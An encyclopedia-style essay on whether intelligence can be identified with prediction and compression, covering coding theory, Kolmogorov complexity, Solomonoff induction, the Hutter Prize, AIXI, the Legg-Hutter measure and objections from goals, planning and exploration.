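# Objections to identifying intelligence with prediction and compression

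## What it means to say that intelligence is prediction or compression

Some AI researchers hold that intelligence is fundamentally the ability to predict, and that the ability to predict is the same as the ability to compress data. Compression here means lossless compression. A zip program, for example, stores a file in fewer bits, and a matching program can recover the original exactly. The mathematics goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication and to work that Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin did independently in the 1960s. The idea has become more important in practice because the language models behind current chatbots are first trained to predict the next piece of text.

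The best-known expression of the view is the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress an extract of Wikipedia that is now one gigabyte long. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has run it since 2006, with a nominal fund of €500,000. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes from September 2024. That figure includes the decompressing program and is about a ninth of the extract's original size.

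Critics answer that a system could compress very well and still have no goals, take no actions or learn very slowly. Much of that dispute depends on a few ideas with exact definitions.

### Why a predictor is also a compressor

A predictor assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. A compressor can use those probabilities to give short codewords to likely symbols and long codewords to unlikely ones. So that the receiver can tell where each codeword ends, no codeword may be the beginning of another. This restricts how many codewords can be short, because the lengths must satisfy Kraft's inequality, which says that the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords cannot exceed 1. A one-bit codeword uses half of that limit and a three-bit codeword uses an eighth. The average message is shortest when a symbol of probability p gets a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, so a symbol predicted with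 probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one predicted with probability 1/8 takes 3.

In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) illustrates the saving with a race of eight horses. Four of them win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four with probability 1/64 each. Recording the winner by number takes 3 bits per race, while a code fitted to the probabilities takes 2 bits on average.

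Now take the string AABA, from a four-letter alphabet. A good predictor gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 at every step. A bad one gives them 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2.

| Symbol | Good predictor | Bits | Bad predictor | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Whole string | 1/32 | 5 | 1/4096 | 12 |

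Writing each letter with a fixed two-bit label would take 8 bits, so confident wrong predictions are worse than none.

Real probabilities are seldom powers of two, so the ideal code length for a letter is usually not a whole number of bits, but a codeword's length has to be. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, solves this by coding the entire message as one number. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the letters in proportion to their probabilities. Under the good predictor, A gets the interval from 0 to 1/2, B gets 1/2 to 3/4, and C and D get an eighth each. The first letter is A, so the encoder keeps 0 to 1/2 and divides it in the same proportions. The second A leaves 0 to 1/4, the B leaves 1/8 to 3/16, and the last A leaves 1/8 to 5/32. In binary, the numbers in that last interval are exactly those that begin 0.00100, so the encoder sends the five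 bits 00100. The decoder uses the same predictor to reconstruct the intervals and recover the letters in order. For most messages the final interval doesn't match a binary prefix exactly, but this adds only a bit or two to the whole message.

The code length of some data under a predictor is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the predictor's probabilities. The average code length per symbol is the log loss, which language models are first trained to minimize. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that ordinary language-model training already optimizes for maximum compression.

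Any compressor can also be used as a predictor, by appending each possible next symbol to the text so far and measuring how much the compressed file grows. If one letter adds 1 bit and another adds 5, the compressor is in effect predicting that the first is 16 times as likely as the second. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, a common file compressor, and had it continue half-finished images. The results were much noisier than those of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They also note that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a model that compresses well will generate good samples, because small errors accumulate as it builds on its own output. The mathematics equates compression with prediction as measured by log loss, which is narrower than what "predicting well" means in everyday speech.

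A second catch is that the receiver needs the predictor as well as the compressed data. In their measurements, Chinchilla, a model trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% of their original size according to the results table (43.4% according to the abstract), while PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. But when the researchers included the model's parameters, at two bytes each, the compressed gigabyte came to about 140 times its original size. The next ideas differ on whether and how to count the predictor as part of the message.

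### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops, however long that program takes to run. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones and no other pattern. A predictor that gives each zero a probability of 4/5 compresses it to about 7,200 bits.

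Programs can exploit regularities that no table of frequencies would reveal. The digits of π look evenly distributed and patternless in statistical tests, so a code based on their frequencies needs more than three bits per digit, but a short program can print any number of them. Most strings have no regularity of either kind. The Hutter Prize's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* uses a counting argument to show that less than 0.4% of all files can be shortened by even one byte, because there are too few shorter files to encode the rest. No compressor can shorten every file, so one that shortens Wikipedia must be exploiting regularities in Wikipedia's text.

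The definition does not specify the programming language, or reference machine, for the program. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. A Python program for x becomes a LISP program for x if you put a Python interpreter written in LISP in front of it. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter, which does not depend on x, so the difference matters little for long strings. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected the complexities on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be nearly the same on all of them.

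That claim depends on which machines count as "reasonable". In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) admit that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1 because the string is built into the machine. They set such machines aside as unnatural, but concede that there is no agreed definition of a natural one. The theorem is little help for short strings, where a few hundred bits determine which description is shortest.

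No program can compute K. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with complexity above 2,000 bits. If the second program's fixed instructions took 1,000 bits, stating the number 2,000 would add about 23 more. A program of about 1,023 bits would then print a string that, by definition, no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. K can still be approximated from above, since every working compressor gives an upper bound on it. But someone who found the shortest possible archive of Wikipedia would have no general method for confirming that it was the shortest.

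### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction. The method gives every program that is a predictor a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and predicts with the weighted average of their predictions. A 3-bit program therefore starts with 128 times the weight of a 10-bit one. By Kraft's inequality, the starting weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. As each symbol arrives, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to the symbol, so a program that ruled the symbol out drops to zero.

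The guarantee holds because the average, S, includes every predictor q with weight 2^(−ℓ), so the probability S(x) that it gives to any data x is at least 2^(−ℓ) times q(x). Taking logarithms shows that the code length under S exceeds the code length under q by at most ℓ bits. If some 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence perfectly, Solomonoff's mixture needs at most 1,000 extra bits to encode it, whether the sequence has a thousand symbols or a trillion. A bound that Rathmanner and Hutter give implies that, in this case, the probabilities the mixture assigns to wrong next symbols sum to at most about 693 over the whole sequence, so its predictions become nearly perfect.

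An ideal predictor exists in this sense, and Hutter later combined it with a planner to define an ideal agent called AIXI. Like K, the mixture is uncomputable and depends on the reference machine, which determines its weights. The theorem also assumes that some program describes the source of the data.

### Paying for the model

The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a version that people can use. It replaces "all programs" with a manageable set of models and chooses the model M that minimises

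L(M) + log₂(1/P(X|M)),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the second term is the code length of the data X under it. Neither term is safe to minimise alone. A model that contains the data word for word makes the second term zero and the first enormous, while a model that calls all data equally likely is tiny and compresses nothing. For the lopsided string of 10,000 bits, the model is a single number, the frequency of ones. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the leading cost of fitting k such numbers to N observations as (k/2) log₂ N bits, which comes to under 7 bits here, a trifling price for saving almost 2,800.

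The weak point is L(M), because it depends on which code someone chooses. As Grünwald says, the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. For a neural network with billions of parameters, writing out the parameters would take far more bits than everything else.

Sequential coding, also called prequential coding, avoids writing out a network's parameters. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who start with the same untrained network and training procedure. Alice encodes the first item with the untrained network. Both then train on that item, Alice encodes the second with the updated network, and so on. Bob can rebuild each intermediate network from the data he has already decoded, so Alice sends only the encoded data. Learning adds to the length of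 her message through the extra bits needed while the network still predicts badly.

The string AABA is a small example of this. A predictor that starts with a count of one for each letter, and updates the counts as it reads, gives the first A a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the B 1/6 and the last A 3/7. Encoding the string with these probabilities takes 7.1 bits. A predictor given the final frequencies in advance, three A's to one B, would need 3.2 bits. Yang and colleagues call the difference the regret and treat it as the number of bits implicitly used to encode the model. In their experiments with networks that classify small images, the regret correlated with the gap between performance on training data and on new data, with coefficients above 0.9.

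This matters for any claim about intelligence because a network trained on the whole internet can reach a low log loss, but the loss does not measure how much experience it needed. Under sequential coding, slow learning makes the code longer. Memorising without generalising does too, because remembering past items does little to help predict the next one.

### Four claims under one slogan

"Intelligence is compression" can mean at least four things, and people on both sides slide between them.

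Taken literally, the statement that intelligence is prediction or compression is a claim of identity. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Jack Rae's 2023 talk "Compression for AGI" treats "intelligence" and "compression" as synonyms, and *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes their equivalence as the premise of the Hutter Prize. The prize's own pages, however, call compression only "closely related" to intelligence. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some goal or reward. Compression is then one of two key ingredients, along with maximising utility, so on that definition Hutter does not hold the identity claim.

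He does come close to claiming that compression suffices. "Lossless compression implies AI," according to the Hutter Prize answers, which argue that filling in missing words takes grammar, then counting, then knowledge of the subject, so a program that can restore text as well as a person should count as understanding it. One objection is that zip compresses text and understands nothing. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even ordinary file compression involves some sensitivity to structure, but grants that compression alone does not settle what is understood. The zip example refutes the crude claim that any compression is enough, but not the claim worth debating, that sufficiently strong compression would be.

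A weaker thesis, and the easiest to defend, is that intelligence requires compression. Any system that anticipates events better than chance could serve as a compressor, and it is hard to act well without anticipating anything. Even *AGI as Second Being* (2025), which attacks what it calls compressionism, allows that compression is "a tool of intelligence, but not its essence". Its main evidence against compressionism is that Newton and Einstein brought in new concepts rather than refining old predictions. This seems less damaging than intended, because a new concept can shorten the description. In Grünwald's example, a table of falling times shrinks once Newton's law is written at the top. But MDL only ranks the models somebody has proposed, and does not explain how anyone comes to propose a new one.

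The last claim is that compression measures intelligence. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) defends this claim for language models. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) reports that paper's finding as a nearly linear correlation between compression rate and performance on other tasks, and extends the measure to whole agentic systems. But a measure need not be the thing it measures. The height of mercury in a tube, for example, is different from temperature and tracks it only within a certain range.

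An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others. A superb compressor with no goals would refute identity and sufficiency, but compression could still be necessary for intelligence and a good measure of it. If a model became more useful while its predictions of text got worse, that would count against the measure, but not against the claim that intelligence needs some kind of prediction. The complaint that a compression score ignores how much data a system used is also an objection to the measure, and it is much weaker against a score from sequential coding. Identity is the easiest of the four claims to refute, because it entails the other three and is false if any of them is false.

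## Hutter's argument from the best compressor to the best agent

The strongest case for the compression view does not depend on the claim that intelligence is the same thing as prediction and compression. From 2000 onwards, Hutter took Solomonoff's ideal predictor, made its predictions depend on an agent's actions, and added a planner. He gave what he called strong arguments that the result, AIXI, is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible with unlimited computing time.

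### Better compression gives better prediction

In the Hutter Prize's questions and answers, Hutter starts from the digits of π, where anyone who knows the short program can also name the next digit. Solomonoff's error bound extends this to noisy sources, where even a perfect predictor can only get the odds right. Call the true source μ. It can be any rule for assigning probabilities to the next symbol, provided that some program can compute it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest such program. S is Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, states the bound as

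Σₜ E[ Σₐ (S(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 + a constant.

At each time t, the error is the squared difference between the mixture's probability for the next symbol a and the true probability, summed over every possible a. The E averages this error over the sequences that μ might produce. Even over an infinite future, the total stays below about 0.69 times the length of the shortest description of the source, plus a constant.

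This is because wrong probabilities waste bits, and not knowing μ in advance wastes at most about K(μ) bits on average, as with any program in the mixture. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a predictor keeps giving heads a probability of 50%. Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 per toss, and it wastes an average of 0.029 bits per toss. In general, the squared error is never more than ln 2 times the wasted bits. If K(μ) were 1,000 bits, the mixture could make the coin mistake at most about 34,000 times in an infinite run of tosses.

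Because the total error over an infinite sequence is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. The source has to be computable, but it doesn't have to be stationary or settle into stable frequencies. However, nobody can tell in general when the remaining errors will come, and for most sources a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. If it takes a million bits to describe the world and the predictor has seen ten thousand symbols, the bound guarantees nothing yet. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore presents the bound as the justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

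Accurate probabilities lead to good decisions as long as the decisions don't affect what comes next. In one of Hutter's examples, someone chooses between sunglasses and an umbrella. Taking sunglasses means a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain, while taking the umbrella means a loss of 0.1 in the sun and 0.3 in the rain, so the umbrella is better when the probability of rain is above 1/8. Someone who uses the mixture's probabilities will lose little more in the long run than someone who knows the true ones. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and the informed person's total loss is ten million, Hutter's loss bound limits the extra loss to about 2.4%, ignoring the constant.

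The weather doesn't respond to umbrellas, though, and much of what an agent faces does respond to what it does.

### Making the predictions depend on actions

In each cycle of AIXI's setting, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The predictor now has to give probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the action the agent has just chosen. It doesn't have to predict the action, because the agent decides that.

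This takes only a small change to the mathematics. Each program in the mixture now reads the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. It has to print the result of each action before it reads the next one, so that it can't use later actions to explain earlier events. The weights and the error bound stay the same, so whatever actions the agent takes, the mixture's predictions of their results converge on the true probabilities. Planning also needs forecasts many steps ahead, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* extends the convergence results to those.

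But the bound applies only to the history that occurs. An agent that always turns left will learn to predict very well what happens when it turns left, but may never find out what is on the right. Its beliefs affect its actions, which affect the data it gets. A passive predictor doesn't have this problem, because it gets the same data whatever it believes. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) therefore says that accurate predictions are not enough to prove that the agent will behave well, and that no active agent can satisfy a loss bound like the one in the umbrella example.

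### Planning over the predictions

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the whole agent in one line. With the range of each max and sum in parentheses, it is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here k is the current cycle, m is the agent's last cycle, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

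The last sum runs over programs q, each a complete hypothesis about how the world works, and U is the reference machine that runs them. The sum includes a program only if, given the agent's actions from the first cycle to the last, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question. The agent has already seen the early observations and rewards, so AIXI learns by excluding programs that contradict them. Each remaining program contributes a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. This sum is Solomonoff's mixture with actions as input, and it is the only part of the formula that involves compression.

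The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life, so AIXI will give up a reward now for larger ones later. Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might return, using the mixture's weights. Each max picks the action with the highest average. The first is an argmax because the agent needs the action itself rather than its value.

The maxes and sums alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Suppose two cycles remain and only two programs fit the past. Program A is 3 bits long and has a weight of 1/8, or 4/32. Under A, going left gives a reward of 1 each time and going right gives 0. Program B is 5 bits long and has a weight of 1/32. Under B, going right gives a reward of 3 each time and going left gives 0. Whichever way the agent goes first, it learns from the reward which program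 is true and can then take the better action.

| First action | Total reward if A is true | Total reward if B is true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | (4 × 2 + 1 × 3)/32 = 11/32 |
| Right | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | (4 × 1 + 1 × 6)/32 = 10/32 |

AIXI would go left. (Dividing both scores by the total weight would turn them into expected rewards without changing which is higher.) An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could score at most 8/32, by going left twice. AIXI scores 3/32 more because it can react to what it learns.

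AIXI is uncomputable, like the mixture it uses, although computable versions exist. Hutter defends studying it because nobody had yet defined the AI problem properly. He argues that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because it is hard to say exactly what those problems are.

In the 2003 paper, Hutter wrote "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal" but did not prove it. He did prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By 2012 he could also report that a variant of AIXI eventually collects as much reward as an agent that knew its environment from the start. These guarantees are much weaker than the one for prediction, and AIXI can fail badly if the reference machine gives it a bad prior.

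### Hutter's claim and Mahoney's

Hutter's wording in the Hutter Prize's questions and answers fits this mathematics well. He names "compression and utility maximization" as the key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence, and says that its other aspects, such as creativity, emerge from them. He describes predicting the environment well as "key for being able to act well". Sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose effects play out over time, then provides a way to choose the best actions using the compressed model. In AIXI, that theory supplies the maxes, the averaging and the total reward. Even when answering whether compression is sufficient for artificial general intelligence, Hutter includes decision theory alongside it.

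Hutter can sound more radical in conversation. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says he sees no difference between compression, understanding and prediction. But he does not include intelligence in that list, and he also says that "prediction is not all we want to do". He describes science as compression once the data have been collected, and treats the design of experiments as a separate matter.

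The stronger claim comes from Matt Mahoney, who runs a text compression benchmark that uses the same gigabyte of Wikipedia as the prize. Mahoney writes in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that Hutter proved in 2000 that "finding the optimal behavior of a rational agent is equivalent to compressing its observations". James Bowery, who had suggested Wikipedia as a benchmark, posted the passage to the newsgroup comp.ai in August 2006 under Mahoney's own heading, *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence* (Bowery, 2006).

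David Kinny replied in the newsgroup that Hutter's 2000 paper doesn't mention compression. He accepted that an agent with an exact model of the probabilities of its observations could both maximise its reward and compress those observations optimally. But he didn't see what a brute-force search through all programs had to do with building intelligent machines on realistic hardware. Mahoney answered that the prize was meant to support "the lesser goal of language modeling", and that AIXI needed no experimental support because it was a proven result.

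The mathematics supports Hutter's version. A good enough model does allow good compression, as Kinny accepted, but compression does not determine behaviour. If every max in the AIXI equation were replaced with a min, the agent would seek the lowest reward instead of the highest. It would still use the same programs with the same weights, so it would compress any history exactly as well as AIXI does, yet it would be about as bad an agent as possible. Hutter himself had written in 2003 that active systems, such as game players, "cannot be reduced to induction systems".

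Mahoney also misdescribes the agent. He says its optimal behaviour is to guess that the shortest program consistent with its experience controls the environment. AIXI instead averages over every consistent program. In the example above, suppose going right under program B gives a reward of 5 instead of 3. Going right first now scores 14/32 and going left first 13/32, so AIXI would go right. An agent that relied on the shortest program alone would still go left.

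The same distinction affects prediction, so even the step from compression to prediction needs more than the shortest possible archive. The mixture's code length for a string differs from the length of the shortest program by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Yet Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, found that when the source is noisy, predictions based on shortest programs do not in general converge on the true probabilities. The coin that lands heads 60% of the time helps show why. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so comparing the shortest program for "heads next" with the shortest for "tails next" can give odds of 1 to 1, 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, but never the correct 3 to 2.

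### From an agent's history to an encyclopedia

AIXI's predictor works on the agent's entire history of actions, observations and rewards, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview Hutter stresses that this history has to go back to the agent's birth. The prize, however, is for compressing a fixed file of Wikipedia text. The file contains no rewards and no actions by the compressor, and nothing the compressor does will change what comes next in it. Applied to the file, Solomonoff's bound would guarantee good predictions of more text from the same source, but not of what happens when a robot moves its arm.

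Hutter's 2012 article addresses this gap in a few sentences. He argues that compressing well is closely related to predicting well and ultimately to acting intelligently. He also calls Wikipedia a good snapshot of human knowledge, and concludes that the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia should "understand" all of that knowledge.

Hutter defends the choice of text further in the Hutter Prize's questions and answers. He agrees that people acquire visual knowledge before language, but doubts that words need visual knowledge to have meaning. Novels are full of descriptions of scenes, and a large body of text relates each word to many others ("house" to "residence", for example). He argues that a system could use enough of these relations to work out a spatial representation of the world without seeing a picture. He thinks it plausible that someone could acquire through text alone any knowledge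 they can demonstrate through text alone, as in Turing's test, and he cites the writer Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf. His practical reason is that photographs and video would add terabytes of data, and most of the effort of compressing them would go into modelling physics rather than cognition.

Keller's case suggests that a mind can do without sight and hearing, but not that it can do without interaction, because she could touch things, act on them and feel what happened. Mahoney points out that a blind person can know that the sky is blue because someone said so, but he accepts that nobody learns to swim or to recognise a face from words. He argues that no verbal test could reveal the lack of such knowledge. That may be true, but Hutter defines intelligence by success in a wide range of environments, and in many of them the ability to swim would matter more than the ability to describe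 swimming.

Mahoney has a better argument for text, which doesn't use AIXI. Suppose a machine could compute the probability P(s) of any string s that people might write, including whole conversations. When a judge asks a question q, the machine could give each answer a with probability P(qa)/P(q). Its answers would then have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge couldn't tell the machine from a person. On these grounds, Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) proposed the compression ratio on a standard text as an alternative to Turing's test.

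This argument derives behaviour from prediction alone, without a reward or a planner. But the behaviour imitates the people who produced the text, which is a different goal from maximizing reward in an unknown environment. The argument also requires correct probabilities for every possible conversation, and compressing an encyclopedia into a small archive is not evidence that a program has them. Mahoney says it is not known whether the benchmark will lead to AI. He would consider the problem of building a language model solved if a program could compress the file as well as a person can predict it, but he distinguishes that from building a model that is useful for a particular purpose.

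By one rough measure, compressors have already reached that level. Shannon had people guess successive letters of English text and estimated from their guesses that it contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. The prize's current record is about 0.89 bits per character. The comparison probably makes the compressor look better than it is, because a quarter of the file consists of tables, links and other markup, which Mahoney expected to be easier to predict than prose. The record-holding program has no goals and chooses no actions, so a score in the human range on this file can't be enough to make something an agent.

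*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* criticises the fixed file for a different reason. It argues that a frozen encyclopedia mostly tests how well a system captures local regularities in text, and proposes scoring systems on edits that people have yet to make to Wikipedia. A system would need at least a partial model of the world to predict which facts will go out of date. Such a contest would be closer to AIXI's situation, in which the future is unknown, but the system would still only predict, while AIXI also chooses actions.

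Hutter's theory offers a better link between text and agents than the one he uses to defend the prize. In the 2011 article, he suggests giving the universal predictor our existing scientific knowledge as extra input before it starts predicting. The limit on its errors then depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the environment *given* that knowledge, which could be far less than K(μ). If an encyclopedia describes much of the world in which an agent will act, reading it first could save the agent's predictor many mistakes. Text would then give the predictor inside AIXI a head start, but the agent would still need its own experience, a reward and a planner.

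## The objection that compression leaves out goals, planning and action

A predictor gives probabilities for what will happen next. It doesn't decide which outcomes are worth pursuing, search for a plan to achieve them, or choose what data to collect. Critics of the compression view think a definition of intelligence has to include these things. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), said in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because it "doesn't change the world". The tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them.

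Hutter's own definition of intelligence includes goals too. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter discuss an old definition of intelligence as the possession of knowledge, and ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They require that an agent be able to use its knowledge effectively for some purpose. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

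### A measure that counts reward

Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves its weight.

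Compression appears only in that weight, which depends on the environment, not the agent. An accurate forecast or a short description raises the agent's score only if it helps the agent get reward. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does, so an excellent predictor would score no better there than an agent that did nothing.

Another of their examples isolates planning. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down for a larger one. The rewards halve with each cycle to keep the total finite. Over the first two cycles, resting twice earns 1/32 + 1/64, or 3/64, while climbing and sliding earns 0 + 1/4, or 16/64. An agent that maximises its next reward will rest, and one that maximises the sum of its next two rewards will climb. Both could use the same table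 of past results and make equally good predictions, yet the second would earn more than five times as much.

This is why Legg and Hutter prefer their measure to the C-Test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles graded by complexity (for example, a, d, g, j should be followed by m). The puzzles don't respond to anything the test-taker does. Criticising another static test, they write that succeeding in the real world "requires you to be more than an insightful spectator". They also report the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. A young child knows a lot about how to interact with the world, but little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

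Someone who thinks that intelligence is prediction could say that Legg and Hutter have defined it as something else, but couldn't then appeal to AIXI for support, because AIXI by construction gets the highest possible score on their measure.

Legg and Hutter justify the weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this justification. An agent that plans with such weights can also make serious mistakes, even when its predictions are excellent.

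### How an agent can predict perfectly and do badly

A poor choice of reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a predictor's total loss. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

Suppose an agent is in a room where staying earns a reward of 0.1 a step and leaving would earn 1 a step. The agent's prior (the probabilities it starts with) assigns only 5% to this true description of the world. The other 95% goes to a world where staying also earns 0.1 a step but leaving earns 0 forever. The expected reward for leaving is therefore 0.05 a step, which is less than 0.1, so the agent stays.

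It then receives 0.1 at every step, exactly as it predicted. Both descriptions of the world predict the same thing for an agent that stays, so its observations never change the 95% probability. If the agent did leave, it would receive a reward it had given a probability of 5%. Its loss on that prediction would be log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, and its predictions would be perfect from then on.

| Over 1,000 steps | Bits lost to the bad prior | Reward lost |
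|---|---|---|
| The agent stays | 0 | 900 |
| The agent leaves at once | 4.3 | 0 |

The agent that stays is the better of the two by the standard of compression, although it loses 0.9 a step. Its history is also very easy to compress, because it is one number repeated. An agent whose only aim was to keep its observations predictable would have a reason to choose a room where little changes.

Leike and Hutter prove a general version of this. For any computable policy and any small threshold ε, they construct a universal mixture under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above ε. The mixture puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like an ordinary universal mixture until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives zero reward forever. They call this mixture a dogmatic prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016)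 adapts the proof by pairing every environment in the mixture with a heavily weighted variant that penalizes departures from the policy.

The result applies even to tasks that reward correct predictions. In 2012, Hutter wrote that it was natural to expect AIXI to be an optimal predictor if it was rewarded for correct predictions, although he noted that the proven results were weak. Leike and Hutter's counterexample is a policy that guesses every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI earns an average reward of 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. The mixture inside AIXI still learns to predict the rewards that its own wrong guesses will bring. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids the problem, because a threat about the distant future can't affect its choice.

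The theorem also weakens earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is, because for any policy some environment rewards it and penalizes the others. The Legg-Hutter score also depends on the reference machine. With a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the highest possible, and an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine is used to weight the environments.

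The natural defence is that nobody would choose such a perverse machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. One proposal for ruling them out requires that a candidate machine and a standard one can each run the other's programs using only a short translator. For a threshold of 0.05, the dogmatic machine needs a translator of at most 5 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, which takes few bits for a policy as simple as staying put. The theorem therefore shows that being universal and predicting well are not enough to make a prior sensible, though it doesn't show that a sensible prior would fail in this way.

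Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start exploiting its beliefs almost immediately, when most of them come from its prior. If it then explores too little, it never corrects the prior's biases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the room, the agent would pick the true description 5% of the time, leave, and discover its mistake.

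But this would be a terrible policy if leaving did earn 0 for ever. BayesExp, an agent with extra exploration built in, approaches the best achievable reward on average whichever reference machine it uses. To do so, it must take actions that it estimates are very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous. It can even satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, since it then only has to do as well as any agent could from there. Exploration is safer in environments where the agent can recover from any mistake, and Leike and Hutter note that in one class of these, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead learns to act optimally.

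How much an agent should explore depends on what it stands to gain or lose and on how uncertain it is. A compression score takes the data as given, so it can't measure what an agent loses by failing to collect data that would have changed its mind.

### Predicting people and acting in the world

Sutton argues that language models differ in kind from systems that learn from experience, because they learn from data that people's choices produced. He told Patel that a model of the world would predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. Its training examples each consist of a situation and what somebody did in it. An agent that learns from experience predicts the result of an action, takes the action and finds out whether the prediction was right.

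Patel objected that predicting the next token already involves making a prediction and correcting it. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world will respond. This seems hasty, because the training text contains both sides of conversations and the results of experiments, so a model trained on it has to predict replies and results as well. The model can't choose the questions or experiments, though, and can learn only from those that other people chose and wrote down. In that respect it is like the agent in the room, except that millions of people have explored on its behalf.

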